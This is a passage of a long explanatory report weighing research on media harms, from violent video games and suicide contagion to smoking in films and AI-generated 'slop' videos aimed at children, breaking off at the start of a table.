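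An assistant who did not know the purpose of the study looked up each game's official European rating. About two thirds of the nearly 1,600 games the teenagers named carried a badge for violence. Przybylski and Weinstein then added up the time each teenager spent on those violent games, which averaged about two hours a day. About half the girls and two thirds of the boys had played at least one violent game.

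They had calculated that 443 pairs would give them a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, so their sample was more than large enough to find the effect that earlier surveys reported. They found a correlation of 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.10. Using the games' age ratings, or American ratings instead of European ones, made no real difference. They also found no point beyond which heavy play went with worse behaviour, and no link between violent games and how considerate the carers thought their children were.

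The result rules out a correlation as large as 0.21 in this group, but not one of 0.08, which is within the range. The analysis also controlled for the teenagers' own ratings of their aggression. If games had made some of them more aggressive, those ratings would reflect part of the change, and the adjustment would remove that part from the result. Before any adjustment, time spent on violent games and carers' ratings of aggression correlated at 0.08, almost exactly what Prescott and colleagues had found.

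Przybylski and Weinstein also show how easily they could have published an alarming result from the same data. As a check on the other answers, the teenagers had rated their agreement with the statement "I spend a lot of time playing video games", and agreement correlated with aggression at 0.25. They write that without the public plan, they might have built the paper around this correlation. A researcher who wanted a reassuring result could have reported instead that teenagers who had played any violent game in the past month got slightly better reports from their carers than those who had not (r = −0.15).

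Their survey covered a single point in time and relied on teenagers' memory for hours played. They called for records from the games companies instead. Johannes et al. (2022) obtained such records for two online shooters, matched them with players' reports of their feelings, and found no measurable effect of time played on aggressive mood. The records avoid errors in remembered hours, but an aggressive mood is even further from violence than giving someone a noise blast.

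Other researchers have run longer experiments. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V* or the gentle household game *The Sims 3* for two months, or to play no game. They tested aggression, empathy and mood extensively before and after, and found no significant changes. The group was small and included only adults, so the experiment is better evidence on whether violent play quickly makes people more aggressive or callous than on how it affects a child who starts at nine.

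Researchers who think violent games cause aggression now report more modest findings. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, a 2019 paper, accepts a causal effect but calls the typical effect "not large" and argues that some studies should therefore be expected to miss it. This is statistically reasonable, but it also means that a null result no longer counts for much against the theory, which critics consider convenient for its supporters.

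### Crime when the games come out

None of this research directly tests the claim people made after Columbine. Murder and serious assault, like suicide, are too rare to study with surveys of this size, so researchers have to use crime figures for whole populations.

The release of a popular game is a rough natural experiment, because millions of copies reach young men within weeks. In 2015, Patrick Markey, Charlotte Markey and Juliana French compared American video game sales with crime figures. Over 33 years, yearly sales had no relation to violent crime, either at the time or up to four years later. In months when people bought more games, the police recorded fewer serious assaults, and murders tended to fall in the months after a popular violent game came out. The economists Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward reported in 2016 that they had found no sign that violent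 games increased crime, and that the games may have reduced it.

A likely reason for a decrease is that young men who spend the weekend playing at home are not out drinking and fighting. A football video game would have the same effect. If so, sales figures combine the effect of staying in with any effect of violent content, and a small rise in aggression among some players could be hidden by the larger number who stayed in. Researchers also have to adjust for seasonal patterns, because publishers choose their release dates, often just before Christmas. The sales studies therefore can't rule out that a game made some player violent, but they make it very hard to maintain that games cause violent crime on a noticeable scale.

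People often compare countries. *Moral Panics and the Video Game Debate*, for example, notes that people in Japan and South Korea play video games at least as much as Americans do, yet both countries have far less violent crime. The comparison refutes the claim that games are the main cause of American violence. It is weak evidence against a small effect, because the countries also differ in guns, poverty, policing and much else.

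### The Supreme Court and the psychologists' association

In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The games industry sued, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The majority held that games are speech, like books and films, so the state had to show that it was addressing a real problem and that the restriction was necessary. California relied mainly on psychological research by Anderson and others.

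Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the studies "do not prove that violent video games cause minors to act aggressively". He said that most showed only correlation and that any effects they found were small, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after a violent game. He added that Anderson had reported similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California had no plans to restrict. Scalia also listed earlier scares, including the one over comic books.

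The Court decided who had to prove what, a narrower question than whether games do harm. Przybylski and Weinstein summarise the ruling as finding too little evidence of harm to uphold such a law. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, reviewed the same research and thought judges should defer to a legislature that had relied on experts. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but warned against assuming that new kinds of games would affect children no differently from books. The same evidence might have been enough for a parent or a voluntary rating scheme, even though it fell short of what the American constitution requires for a ban.

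The American Psychological Association (APA), the main US professional body for psychologists, had been warning about violent games since a 2005 resolution. When it began a review, 230 scholars wrote to it in 2013 to say that the research was too inconsistent to support such statements, according to *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder*. The APA's task force examined research from 2009 to 2013 and reported in 2015.

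The American Psychological Association's new resolution called the link between violent video games and aggressive behaviour "one of the most studied and best established", according to Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*. Its task force found insufficient evidence of a link with crime or delinquency. The association's own media psychology division thought newspaper readers had missed this distinction, and in 2017 it urged politicians and journalists to stop linking violent games to serious violence. Ferguson and others later rechecked the task force's calculations in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*. They objected to its statistics and to language that made the evidence sound conclusive.

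In 2020 the APA revised its position. It kept its claim of a small, reliable association between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but now stated explicitly that there was not enough evidence of a causal link to violent behaviour. It said that blaming violence on games "is not scientifically sound" and warned that doing so distracts people from better-established causes, such as a history of violence. People who cite the statement as proof that games are harmful, or that they are harmless, leave out either the association or the lack of evidence that games cause violence.

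### Research in 2025 and 2026

The most recent exchange concerns a Czech study in which David Lacko, Hana Machackova and David Smahel followed adolescents from the age of 11, questioning them every six months for about two years. They asked separately whether teenagers who play violent games more than their classmates are more aggressive than those classmates, and whether a teenager who plays them more than usual then becomes more aggressive than usual. Older studies had combined these questions. A miserable home can produce the first pattern even if games have no effect, but it can hardly explain the second if the home stays the same. In 2024 the researchers reported no good evidence that violent games changed individual teenagers' aggression.

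Early in 2026 Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman published a reanalysis arguing that this conclusion was unwarranted. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel replied in June with *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026). Among other things, the two sides disagreed about how to score exposure when a teenager names up to three games. The Czech team had used the most violent of them, while Teng and Bushman preferred an average that also counted time spent playing. The Czech team reran its analyses with several scores and conceded that the results were not fully consistent across them. They said that no version consistently supported the idea that violent games made players more aggressive or less empathetic, and that in some versions violent play was followed by slightly less aggression.

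Lacko and colleagues also reported errors in the reanalysis. One participant had named games that scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's data file listed the average as 4. Lacko and colleagues admitted that they had themselves printed several of their hypotheses in reverse. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the data are public, so anyone can check the averages, which was not possible with Fredric Wertham's case notes.

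The larger disagreement is about whether the study could have detected the harm. Teng and Bushman suggested that most of it might have happened before the children joined, so researchers should not expect to see change during the study. Lacko and colleagues answered that a theory compatible with rising, falling and unchanged aggression cannot be tested. They are right that the theory's defenders have never said how large an effect to expect, at what age, or after how many hours. But children do play before the age of 11, and a study that starts at that age will miss any earlier effects.

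Research on younger children is scarce, and the closest evidence is about television. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) compared parents' reports of what preschoolers watched with what the same children said about themselves eleven years later. Boys who had seen more violent programmes reported more physical aggression as teenagers. Families who let a small child watch violent programmes may also have differed from other families in ways the study did not measure.

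Other new results are just as divided. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a 2025 study of junior high school students in China, reported that violent media made students more aggressive and that aggressive students sought out violent media. Ubaradka and Khanganba (2025), in *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing*, tested whether violent media might increase aggression by making people worse at reading friendly faces, and found no such bias.

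Nobody has shown that violent games cause violent crime. The American Psychological Association agrees, though it still maintains that they increase aggression. Researchers still disagree about milder aggression. Long-term studies have found effect sizes between zero and about 0.08, and the estimates tend to shrink as the measurements improve.

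## Two warnings that research supported: suicide coverage and smoking in films

Two other warnings about the media have held up better than the one about violent games. One is that prominent coverage of a suicide leads to more suicides, and the other is that smoking in films leads young people to start smoking. Critics have challenged both, and some of their objections still stand.

### News stories and suicide

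Suicide contagion is a rise in suicides after prominent coverage or portrayal of a suicide. Researchers also call it the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself after the woman he loves rejects him. People said at the time that young men were copying him, and some countries banned the book. The evidence was anecdotal, as it was for the claims about Dungeons & Dragons.

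In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968 increased immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide. The rise was larger when the story got more publicity, and it occurred mainly where people could read about it. These last two findings are the most persuasive, because a rise alone might be a coincidence, or hard times might have caused both the publicised suicide and the others.

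Economic hardship remained the main rival explanation. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), a re-examination of Phillips's work, extended the data to 1977 and again found a rise after prominent suicides, but suggested that the business cycle might explain it, since more prominent people may kill themselves when the economy turns down. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily South Korean records from 2005 to 2018 and found 16.4% more suicides within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. This makes the economic explanation less likely, because an economy does not change that fast. Women and younger people reacted most, and people responded more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own sex.

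### The Vienna underground

Suicides on the Vienna underground rose steeply between 1984 and mid-1987. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines for journalists and began talks with the newspapers, which agreed to stop reporting such cases. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994) reported in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* that deaths fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed down for five years. In *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, Etzersdorfer and Sonneck counted attempts as well as deaths, found a fall of more than 80%, and reported that the numbers were still fairly low in 1996.

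This is unusually good evidence because some people deliberately reduced the exposure while others counted the outcome. By contrast, nobody offered Canadian senators any figures on delinquency when Canada banned crime comics.

This evidence still has two weaknesses. Campaigners tend to act when the numbers are at their worst, and an exceptionally bad run often ends by itself, though that does not easily explain why the numbers stayed low for nine years. People might also have died elsewhere instead. National figures make that somewhat less likely, since Austria had about 81 fewer suicides a year than expected after the guidelines, but the plausible range is 13 to 149.

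More recent work points the same way. In *How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour*, Marzano and colleagues (2025) followed news coverage and incidents at a single location for seven years and found that incidents rose and fell with the volume of earlier coverage. When they left out reports of murder-suicides, the link held over a shorter period.

The World Health Organization and many national bodies now publish guidelines like Vienna's. They ask journalists not to describe methods, glorify the death or keep returning to the same case, and to say where people can get help. In the United States and Canada people can call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123.

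### What the pooled studies found

The fullest summary of the research on news coverage of suicide is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020). It covers 31 studies that compared suicides before and after news reports, with a follow-up of two months at most. Its main results come from the 20 studies with fewer weaknesses.

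After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%). When reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Suicides rose more after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of politicians and other public figures (8%), which makes sense if people react most to the death of someone they feel they know.

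A rise of 13% means many deaths, even though it barely changes any one reader's risk. In the United States, about 3,000 people aged 10 to 64 died by suicide in an average month between 2013 and 2017, so a 13% rise would mean about 390 more deaths in one month. After the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, the United States recorded about 10% more suicides than expected over five months, or 1,841 extra deaths. In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) modelled the spread of suicidal thoughts after his death and after two celebrity deaths in 2018, and estimated a large but brief increase both times.

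The pooled figure is probably somewhat too high. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished, and the studies they included varied a great deal. Three of the 14 studies behind the 13% figure were about Robin Williams, and without two of them the rise was 10%. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, which covers South Korea, argues that researchers often choose which deaths to examine without explaining why and may prefer those whose effect already looked large. Because the studies stopped within two months, they also cannot show how many of the people who died would otherwise have died a little later.

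Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found almost no effect when they counted all news about suicide, not only coverage of celebrity deaths, with suicides rising 0.2% for each extra article. That estimate came from only five studies, most of which followed events for a day or so. At the top of the estimate's plausible range, ten extra articles would still mean about 8% more deaths. Searches for all articles about suicide also mix lurid front pages with advice on prevention.

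*Suicide in the media*, an earlier review by the sociologist Steven Stack, suggests that the kind of coverage matters. Only 36% of the studies he collected had found a copycat effect, but this was a simple tally of positive and negative results, and a small study can easily miss a rise of 13%. Studies of stories with negative definitions of suicide were 99% less likely to find an effect, and studies of television reports were 79% less likely. Stack noted that television stories receive less coverage than print stories, so the television result fits Phillips's finding about publicity.

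### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

Most of this research concerns real deaths rather than fictional ones. In March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl who kills herself and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Suicide prevention organisations immediately protested that the series ignored the guidelines and might lead to imitation. Researchers could test that warning once the national death records for 2017 came out.

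Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, examined monthly US suicide rates from 2013 to 2017. After adjusting for season and the existing upward trend, they found that suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds were 29% higher than expected in April 2017, the worst month of the five years. They estimated 195 extra deaths by the end of December. Neither adult suicide rates nor the homicide rate changed noticeably. They checked homicides in case something else had disrupted young people's lives that spring.

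The researchers had expected girls to be the most affected. But the rise was clear only among boys.

The communication researcher Daniel Romer doubted the result for that reason and reanalysed the same data in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). He too found a rise among boys in April, but he found an equally large one in March, when the series was available only on the last day. He found no increase over the three months after the release. Among girls, he found a small rise in April that could have been due to chance.

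In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019) analysed American deaths at ages 10 to 19, using figures from 1999 onward. They found that suicides rose proportionally more among girls than among boys.

| Analysis | Ages | Boys | Girls | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues | 10 to 17 | 35% rise in April | 15% rise in April, possibly chance | 195, April to December |
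| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | 10 to 19 | 12% rise, April to June | 22% rise, April to June | 94, April to June |
| Romer | 10 to 17 | April rise, but no larger than March's | Small April rise, possibly chance | No estimate |

The results for girls conflict less than they seem to. Fewer girls than boys die by suicide, so the estimates for girls are rough, and Bridge's estimate of a 15% rise has a plausible range from an 11% fall to a 50% rise. The main disagreements are about March and about how many deaths to expect without the series.

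In *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied that Netflix had shown trailers aimed at young people throughout March. They had planned for this by running their analysis three ways, counting March as before the release, counting it as after, and leaving it out, and the results were similar. They also said that boys could identify with the heroine's distress and that a male character attempts suicide late in the series.

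Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, replied that contagion researchers would not expect a trailer to have as much effect as 13 episodes. People began discussing the series heavily on Twitter only in April, and one study found no noticeable rise in searches about suicide before then. Romer's argument seems stronger, but if something else raised the March figure, it could have raised April's too.

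The argument about expected deaths is harder to settle, because both methods can mislead. Bridge's team based its estimate of 195 on a forecast from earlier months. Romer objected that the forecast extended a straight line, although the rate among boys had been accelerating, and any further acceleration would look like an effect of the series. Romer instead fitted a curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series did raise deaths for the rest of 2017, the curve would bend upwards to fit them, and some of the effect would be mistaken for part of the trend.

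The estimate of extra deaths depends heavily on this choice. About 1,346 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide between April and December 2017, so Bridge's forecast was about 1,150. If the forecast should have been 10% higher, the excess was about 80 deaths, not 195. Romer suggested using weekly figures to check whether the March rise had ended before the series came out.

Bridge and colleagues cited the 2019 analysis as independent support, but both teams used the same national death records. Another team found an increase in Ontario, Canada, which adds some separate evidence. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (2021), Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues combined the American and Canadian studies and estimated an 18% rise in young people's suicides. They considered only these two studies of deaths after fictional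 portrayals reasonably sound, and both were about this one series.

Evidence on older dramas is mixed. Of the four weaker studies in the same review, only one found an increase, after a German serial about a student's suicide that aired in 1981 and again in 1982. Ferguson (2020), who also disputes the research on violent games, argued that the case for contagion from *13 Reasons Why* was not strong. His pooled analysis found no support for contagion from fiction in general. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues objected that he had combined laboratory experiments with population statistics and left out several key studies. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen called the evidence mixed in *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors*.

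The effect on viewers also seems to have varied. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles on *13 Reasons Why*, lists less stigma and more willingness to seek help, but also more suicidal thoughts among vulnerable viewers. The studies' methods were too weak to establish that the series caused these changes. Nobody knows whether the young people who died by suicide in April 2017 had watched it. Netflix later removed the scene that had drawn most of the criticism.

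The series may well have contributed to some deaths, but the evidence is clearly weaker than for news of celebrity suicides, which many researchers have studied across many deaths.

### Stories of coping

In a 2010 study, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues classified 497 Austrian media items by content and compared them with later suicides. Reports of people who had suicidal thoughts and coped with them were followed by fewer deaths. The researchers named this pattern the Papageno effect, after the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him that he has another way out. According to the psychiatrist David Gratzer, researchers in Toronto have found the same pattern.

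Experimenters have also reported that such stories can reduce suicidal thoughts. Experiments are better evidence of cause, but a brief change in suicidal thoughts is only a proxy for preventing a death. In a survey about the second season of *13 Reasons Why*, vulnerable people who watched to the end were less suicidal afterwards than those who did not watch. Vulnerable viewers who stopped partway seemed to do worse. But people chose whether to keep watching, and some may have stopped because they already felt bad.

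If a portrayal can do harm or good, the two effects might cancel out and leave the total number of suicides unchanged, as Romer suggested for girls after the first season. Bridge's team replied that the data contained no evidence of a protective effect. Romer's suggestion is plausible, but to test it researchers have to classify stories by content before they look at the deaths, as the Austrian team set out to do.

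### Smoking in films

Claims about smoking in films are easier to study in one way, because starting to smoke is common enough to observe in an ordinary long-term study. Madeline Dalton and colleagues published the best-known of these studies in *The Lancet* in 2003. They recruited children aged 10 to 14 in Vermont and New Hampshire who said they had never tried smoking, and asked each which of 50 popular films they had seen. The researchers had counted the smoking scenes in each film, so they could estimate how much smoking each child had seen on screen.

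Dalton's team reached 2,603 of the children again one to two years later. Of the quarter who had seen the most smoking in films, 17% had tried smoking, compared with 3% of the quarter who had seen the least. Part of this gap reflects other differences between the children, since those who see many adult films may also have more friends who smoke or less watchful parents. After the team adjusted for such differences, the most exposed children were 2.7 times as likely to start smoking as the least exposed, according to the summary in *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation*.

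The design avoids some of the problems with the British survey of "video nasties". The children named films, not smoking scenes, so they did not need to know what the researchers were looking for. None of them had smoked at the start, so smokers' taste in films could not explain the result, though boastful answers still might.

Dalton's team also estimated that films accounted for 52% of the smoking that began among these children. For that estimate, they assumed that films caused all of the difference that remained after they adjusted for other factors. But those adjustments had already cut the difference from nearly sixfold to less than threefold, and adjusting for factors they couldn't measure might have cut it further.

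Later studies suggest a smaller effect. *Impact of Smoking and Vaping in Films on Smoking and Vaping Uptake*, a 2022 review, pooled 11 long-term studies with 28,554 participants and found that young people who had seen more smoking in films were 39% more likely to start. If 10 in 100 of the less exposed took up smoking, about 14 in 100 of the more exposed would. Nine one-time surveys gave a higher figure, 93%, perhaps partly because some smokers seek out films with smoking. All nine surveys and most of the long-term studies linked more exposure to more smoking.

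Studies outside the United States have mostly pointed in the same direction. *Prospective study of exposure to smoking imagery in films* followed 33,676 pupils in southern India for a year. Pupils who had seen more of 27 popular films that showed smoking were more likely to become susceptible to smoking, a milder outcome than smoking. After adjustment, the odds were 30% higher in the most exposed group than among pupils who had seen none of the films, though the plausible range ran from 10% lower to 80% higher. The trend across all the exposure groups was less likely to be due to chance than this difference. India requires anti-tobacco messages in films with smoking, but the researchers could not show that seeing them made a difference.

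In *Effect of Viewing Smoking Scenes in Motion Pictures on Subsequent Smoking Desire*, Sohn and Jung (2017) randomly assigned high-school students in South Korea to watch film clips with or without smoking. Boys who saw the smoking scenes wanted a cigarette more. The experiment measured only cravings right after the clips.

In 2012 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesperson on public health, reviewed the research and found the evidence "sufficient" to conclude that smoking in films causes young people to start smoking. "Sufficient" is the strongest of the four grades used in the Surgeon General's reports. Gendall, Hoek and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Exposure to Smoking in Movies on Young Adult Smoking*, also describe the evidence as strong, and regard films as a form of tobacco marketing that survived New Zealand's 1990 advertising ban. One of them, Stanton Glantz,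 had long campaigned to have films with smoking rated for adults.

The main remaining doubt is whether smoking scenes do the harm or merely appear in films that do. Among 137 top-grossing films of 2010, 71% of those rated R contained tobacco, against 31% of those with milder ratings. A child who has seen a lot of smoking has therefore probably also seen a lot of sex, drinking and violence, and has parents who allowed it. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* tries to separate these influences, which is hard because they nearly always occur together. Nobody has had a natural experiment, such as a country where smoking suddenly disappeared from films while everything else in them stayed the same. The true effect seems more likely to be near the pooled 39% than Dalton's 2.7 times.

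### What the supported warnings share

*Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, 2018) reviews the research on news coverage of suicide using several of the standard questions epidemiologists ask to decide whether a link is causal. These include whether results are consistent, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether the harm comes after the exposure. Comparing the two supported warnings with the claim that horror videos corrupted British children highlights six features.

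| Feature | Suicide coverage | Smoking in films | Horror videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific act to copy | Suicide, especially by the reported method | Trying a cigarette | Violence or bad behaviour of any kind |
| People already at risk | People with suicidal thoughts | Teenagers at the age when people start | Children in general |
| Exposure that researchers can date or count | Date and number of stories | Smoking scenes in films seen | Whether a child claimed to have seen a title |
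| Outcome recorded independently | Death records | Usually the young person's own answers | Crimes that someone had linked to a film |
| More exposure, more harm | More publicity, larger rise | Found in most studies | No evidence offered |
| Repeated results | Several countries over decades | Several countries | Young offenders' viewing much like other pupils' |

Naming a specific act matters most, because it makes a claim easy to refute. If news stories about suicide prompt imitation, suicides by the reported method should rise more than suicides overall, and they do. The claim that horror videos corrupt children is too vague to test this way, because campaigners could always find a burglary, a murder or a bad school report to count in its favour.

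A short exposure to suicide coverage could have a serious result because some readers are already at risk. In one American survey, 4% of adults, or 9.4 million people, had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. A news story could cause deaths among such people without making contented readers suicidal. The at-risk group is less clearly defined for smoking, since Dalton's team found a stronger link between seeing smoking in films and starting to smoke among children whose parents did not smoke. For those children, being at the age when people start seems to have been enough to put them at risk.

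Researchers are less likely to see only what they expect when they rely on publication dates and independent records. Fredric Wertham and his colleagues judged for themselves both how much comics had influenced a child and how disturbed the child was. Phillips did not control when a newspaper ran a story or how many people died afterwards. *13 Reasons Why* also had a release date and independent death records, so Romer could point out that suicides had already risen in March, before the show's release. Chatbots that talk to suicidal people raise a similar question about a specific act and a vulnerable group, but each conversation is different and usually private.

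None of the six features requires a large effect. Suppose half of a group of teenagers see a lot of smoking in films, and 13.9% of them start smoking, compared with 10% of the others. The correlation is then about r = 0.06, the same as Ferguson's estimate for video games and aggression. Dismissing the games research only because r is small would therefore mean dismissing the smoking research too. A better reason to treat the two differently is that the film researchers measured the harm itself, a habit that kills many of the people who take it up, while the games researchers mostly measured shoving, arguing and blasts of noise.

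## Violent and disturbing AI videos shown to children

In 1983 a British child who wanted to watch a horror film had to find a shop that would rent it out. A toddler with a tablet can now swipe to a disturbing video without looking for one, because YouTube and TikTok choose what plays next. Since 2025 many of these videos have been AI slop, meaning cheap, mass-produced AI-generated content made to attract views. Campaigners say that slop frightens young children and muddles their thinking, and some people also warn that it makes them violent. Most of the evidence consists of counts of videos, and researchers have hardly begun to measure how the videos affect the children who watch them.

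### From Elsagate to AI cartoons

Disturbing videos were reaching children before generative AI. In 2017, in a scandal that became known as Elsagate, people discovered thousands of videos on YouTube and its children's app, YouTube Kids, that put characters such as Peppa Pig and Elsa from *Frozen* into scenes of graphic violence, sex and drug use. The uploaders used tags like "education" and "fun" to slip past filters, according to *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026). That November, YouTube vice-president Wright conceded in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that some videos were passing as family-friendly when they clearly were not. The company removed more than 150,000 videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Details Its Efforts To Remove More Than 150,000 Inappropriate Children’s Videos* (2017). It also closed more than 50 channels in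 a week and had stopped running advertisements on over 3.5 million videos since June, NDTV reported.

Computer scientists then tried to find out how common such videos were. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019) describes a program that could tell disturbing videos aimed at toddlers from harmless ones with 84.3% accuracy. It concludes that a young child who started with harmless videos and browsed at random was likely to come across a disturbing one. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), a longer account of the work, reports that 1.1% of 233,337 videos related to Elsagate and 0.5% of 154,957 other children's videos were unsuitable for toddlers.

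Both shares are small enough for the program's mistakes to matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless video in a hundred, it would report about 1% even if none of the videos were disturbing. But a small share can still reach many children. If 0.5% of videos are disturbing and a child watches 100 picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one disturbing video is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. YouTube's recommendations are not random, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

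The 2017 clean-up was also incomplete. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) reported that some disturbing children's videos were still online in May 2022, two years after researchers had published a dataset listing them.

AI tools made such videos much easier to produce. In spring 2025 the magazine *Wired* investigated YouTube channels that showed AI-made cartoon gore. According to Android Authority's *Cats, Minions, and body horror* (2025), one of them, Go Cat, described itself as "a fun and exciting YouTube channel for kids". In its videos, smiling cats saw their parents gunned down, and nuclear waste dissolved the Minions, yellow creatures from a children's film series, into worm-like monsters. The clips had hundreds of thousands of views, but comments under them suggested that bots had inflated the numbers, so the view counts are weak evidence of how many children watched.

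### Where the percentages come from

In February 2026 the *New York Times* published Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, a careful look at what YouTube recommends to small children. Over several weeks the newspaper played videos from popular children's channels in a private browser, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts (brief vertical videos) for 15 minutes at a time. It reviewed more than 1,000 videos by hand and used an AI detector as a further check. Many of the AI-made clips claimed to teach toddlers the alphabet or the names of animals. In one, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Most of these clips were strange and incoherent but not violent.

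The most widely repeated figure came from a single session. More than 40% of the clips shown in the 15 minutes after a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus" appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. At 20 to 30 seconds a clip, that session would have covered only about 30 to 45 videos, so four more or four fewer such clips would have moved the figure by roughly ten points. Lajka gives no percentage for the other sessions.

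Five weeks later the children's advocacy group Fairplay sent Google and YouTube an open letter signed by 135 organisations and 102 experts. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They asked YouTube to label all AI-generated content, remove it from YouTube Kids, ban AI-made videos directed at children on the main site, stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18, give parents a switch to block it, and stop investing in AI videos for children.

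Fairplay's letter *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026) presents the single session as a general rule about what follows "popular preschool shows like Cocomelon". It also claims that about 21% of all new users' recommended Shorts contained AI slop. That number comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a video software company. Its staff opened one new YouTube account in 2025 and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts were AI-generated. They did not set the account up to imitate a child.

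The letter's claim that the most-watched slop channels "targeting kids" earn over $4.25 million a year has an even weaker basis. In Kapwing's report, $4.25 million is the estimated yearly income of one Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, which features a realistic monkey in human situations. Kapwing based the estimate on the channel's views and an average advertising rate, and did not describe the channel as a children's channel. Gioino's article in *Fortune* then presented the figure as Fairplay's finding.

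Kapwing's later *The TikTok AI Slop Report* covers 2,000 videos displayed under children's hashtags in May 2026, of which 1,147 (57.4%) were slop. The share was 97 out of 100 under #cartoonkids and about one in ten under #babytok. Any video with obvious AI visuals counted as slop, even a carefully made cartoon. Hashtag pages also show what uploaders label as being for children, which may differ from what small children watch, since they seldom browse by hashtag. Still, even a generous correction to the 57% figure would leave a great deal of AI material aimed at children.

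A high share of slop does not mean a high share of gore. Measuring the share of gore requires sorting AI videos by content. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) presents a tool for this, built using real videos from online platforms and a scheme of six types of risk divided into 26 labels. The tool does not measure effects on viewers.

YouTube told *Fortune* that it limits AI content on YouTube Kids to a small set of high-quality channels. But the *Times* had found realistic AI videos on the app and sent YouTube three examples, which the company removed. YouTube also stopped five channels from earning advertising money. Rachel Franz of Fairplay complained that YouTube acts mainly on channels that journalists have named.

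In a broader step, YouTube updated its rules against "mass-produced and repetitious content" in July 2025, as *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) notes. In January 2026 it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin (2026) in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Constantin also reports complaints from people who make their own videos without showing their faces and say they have lost viewers because of the clean-up. The removals have therefore done some harm, though much less than the Comics Code did to horror comics.

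### The carrot, the potato and the "study"

In August 2026 a much stronger claim spread, that AI slop damages children's minds and makes them violent. Its origin is easy to trace.

*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes TikTok videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables torture and kill one another. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, published the short commentary on 10 August. Pugnana and two colleagues at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism, found the videos by monitoring the platform. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. In another, a "Carrot Khalifah" tells his army that "the Carrot State will rise again", a play on an Islamic State slogan. The profile of one account that posted such videos referred to the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, and a commenter wrote "POTATO SUPREMACY".

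Pugnana and colleagues did not say how many videos they examined, how they chose them, or how many people had watched them. They did not question or test any viewers. Their only evidence besides the videos was comments that some TikTok users had left on them.

A week later, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) reported the findings of "a new study", which was the same piece of work. The article names GNET as its source, lists four of the same video apps and repeats the Carrot Khalifah's line. Two other versions, Euronews' *Studie* (2026) in German and Euronews' *دراسة* (2026) in Arabic, left "could" out of their headlines. The videos also got an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Violent Fruit and Vegetable Videos on TikTok Linked to Youth Radicalization*,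 makes the most definite claim of all.

| Text | Wording |
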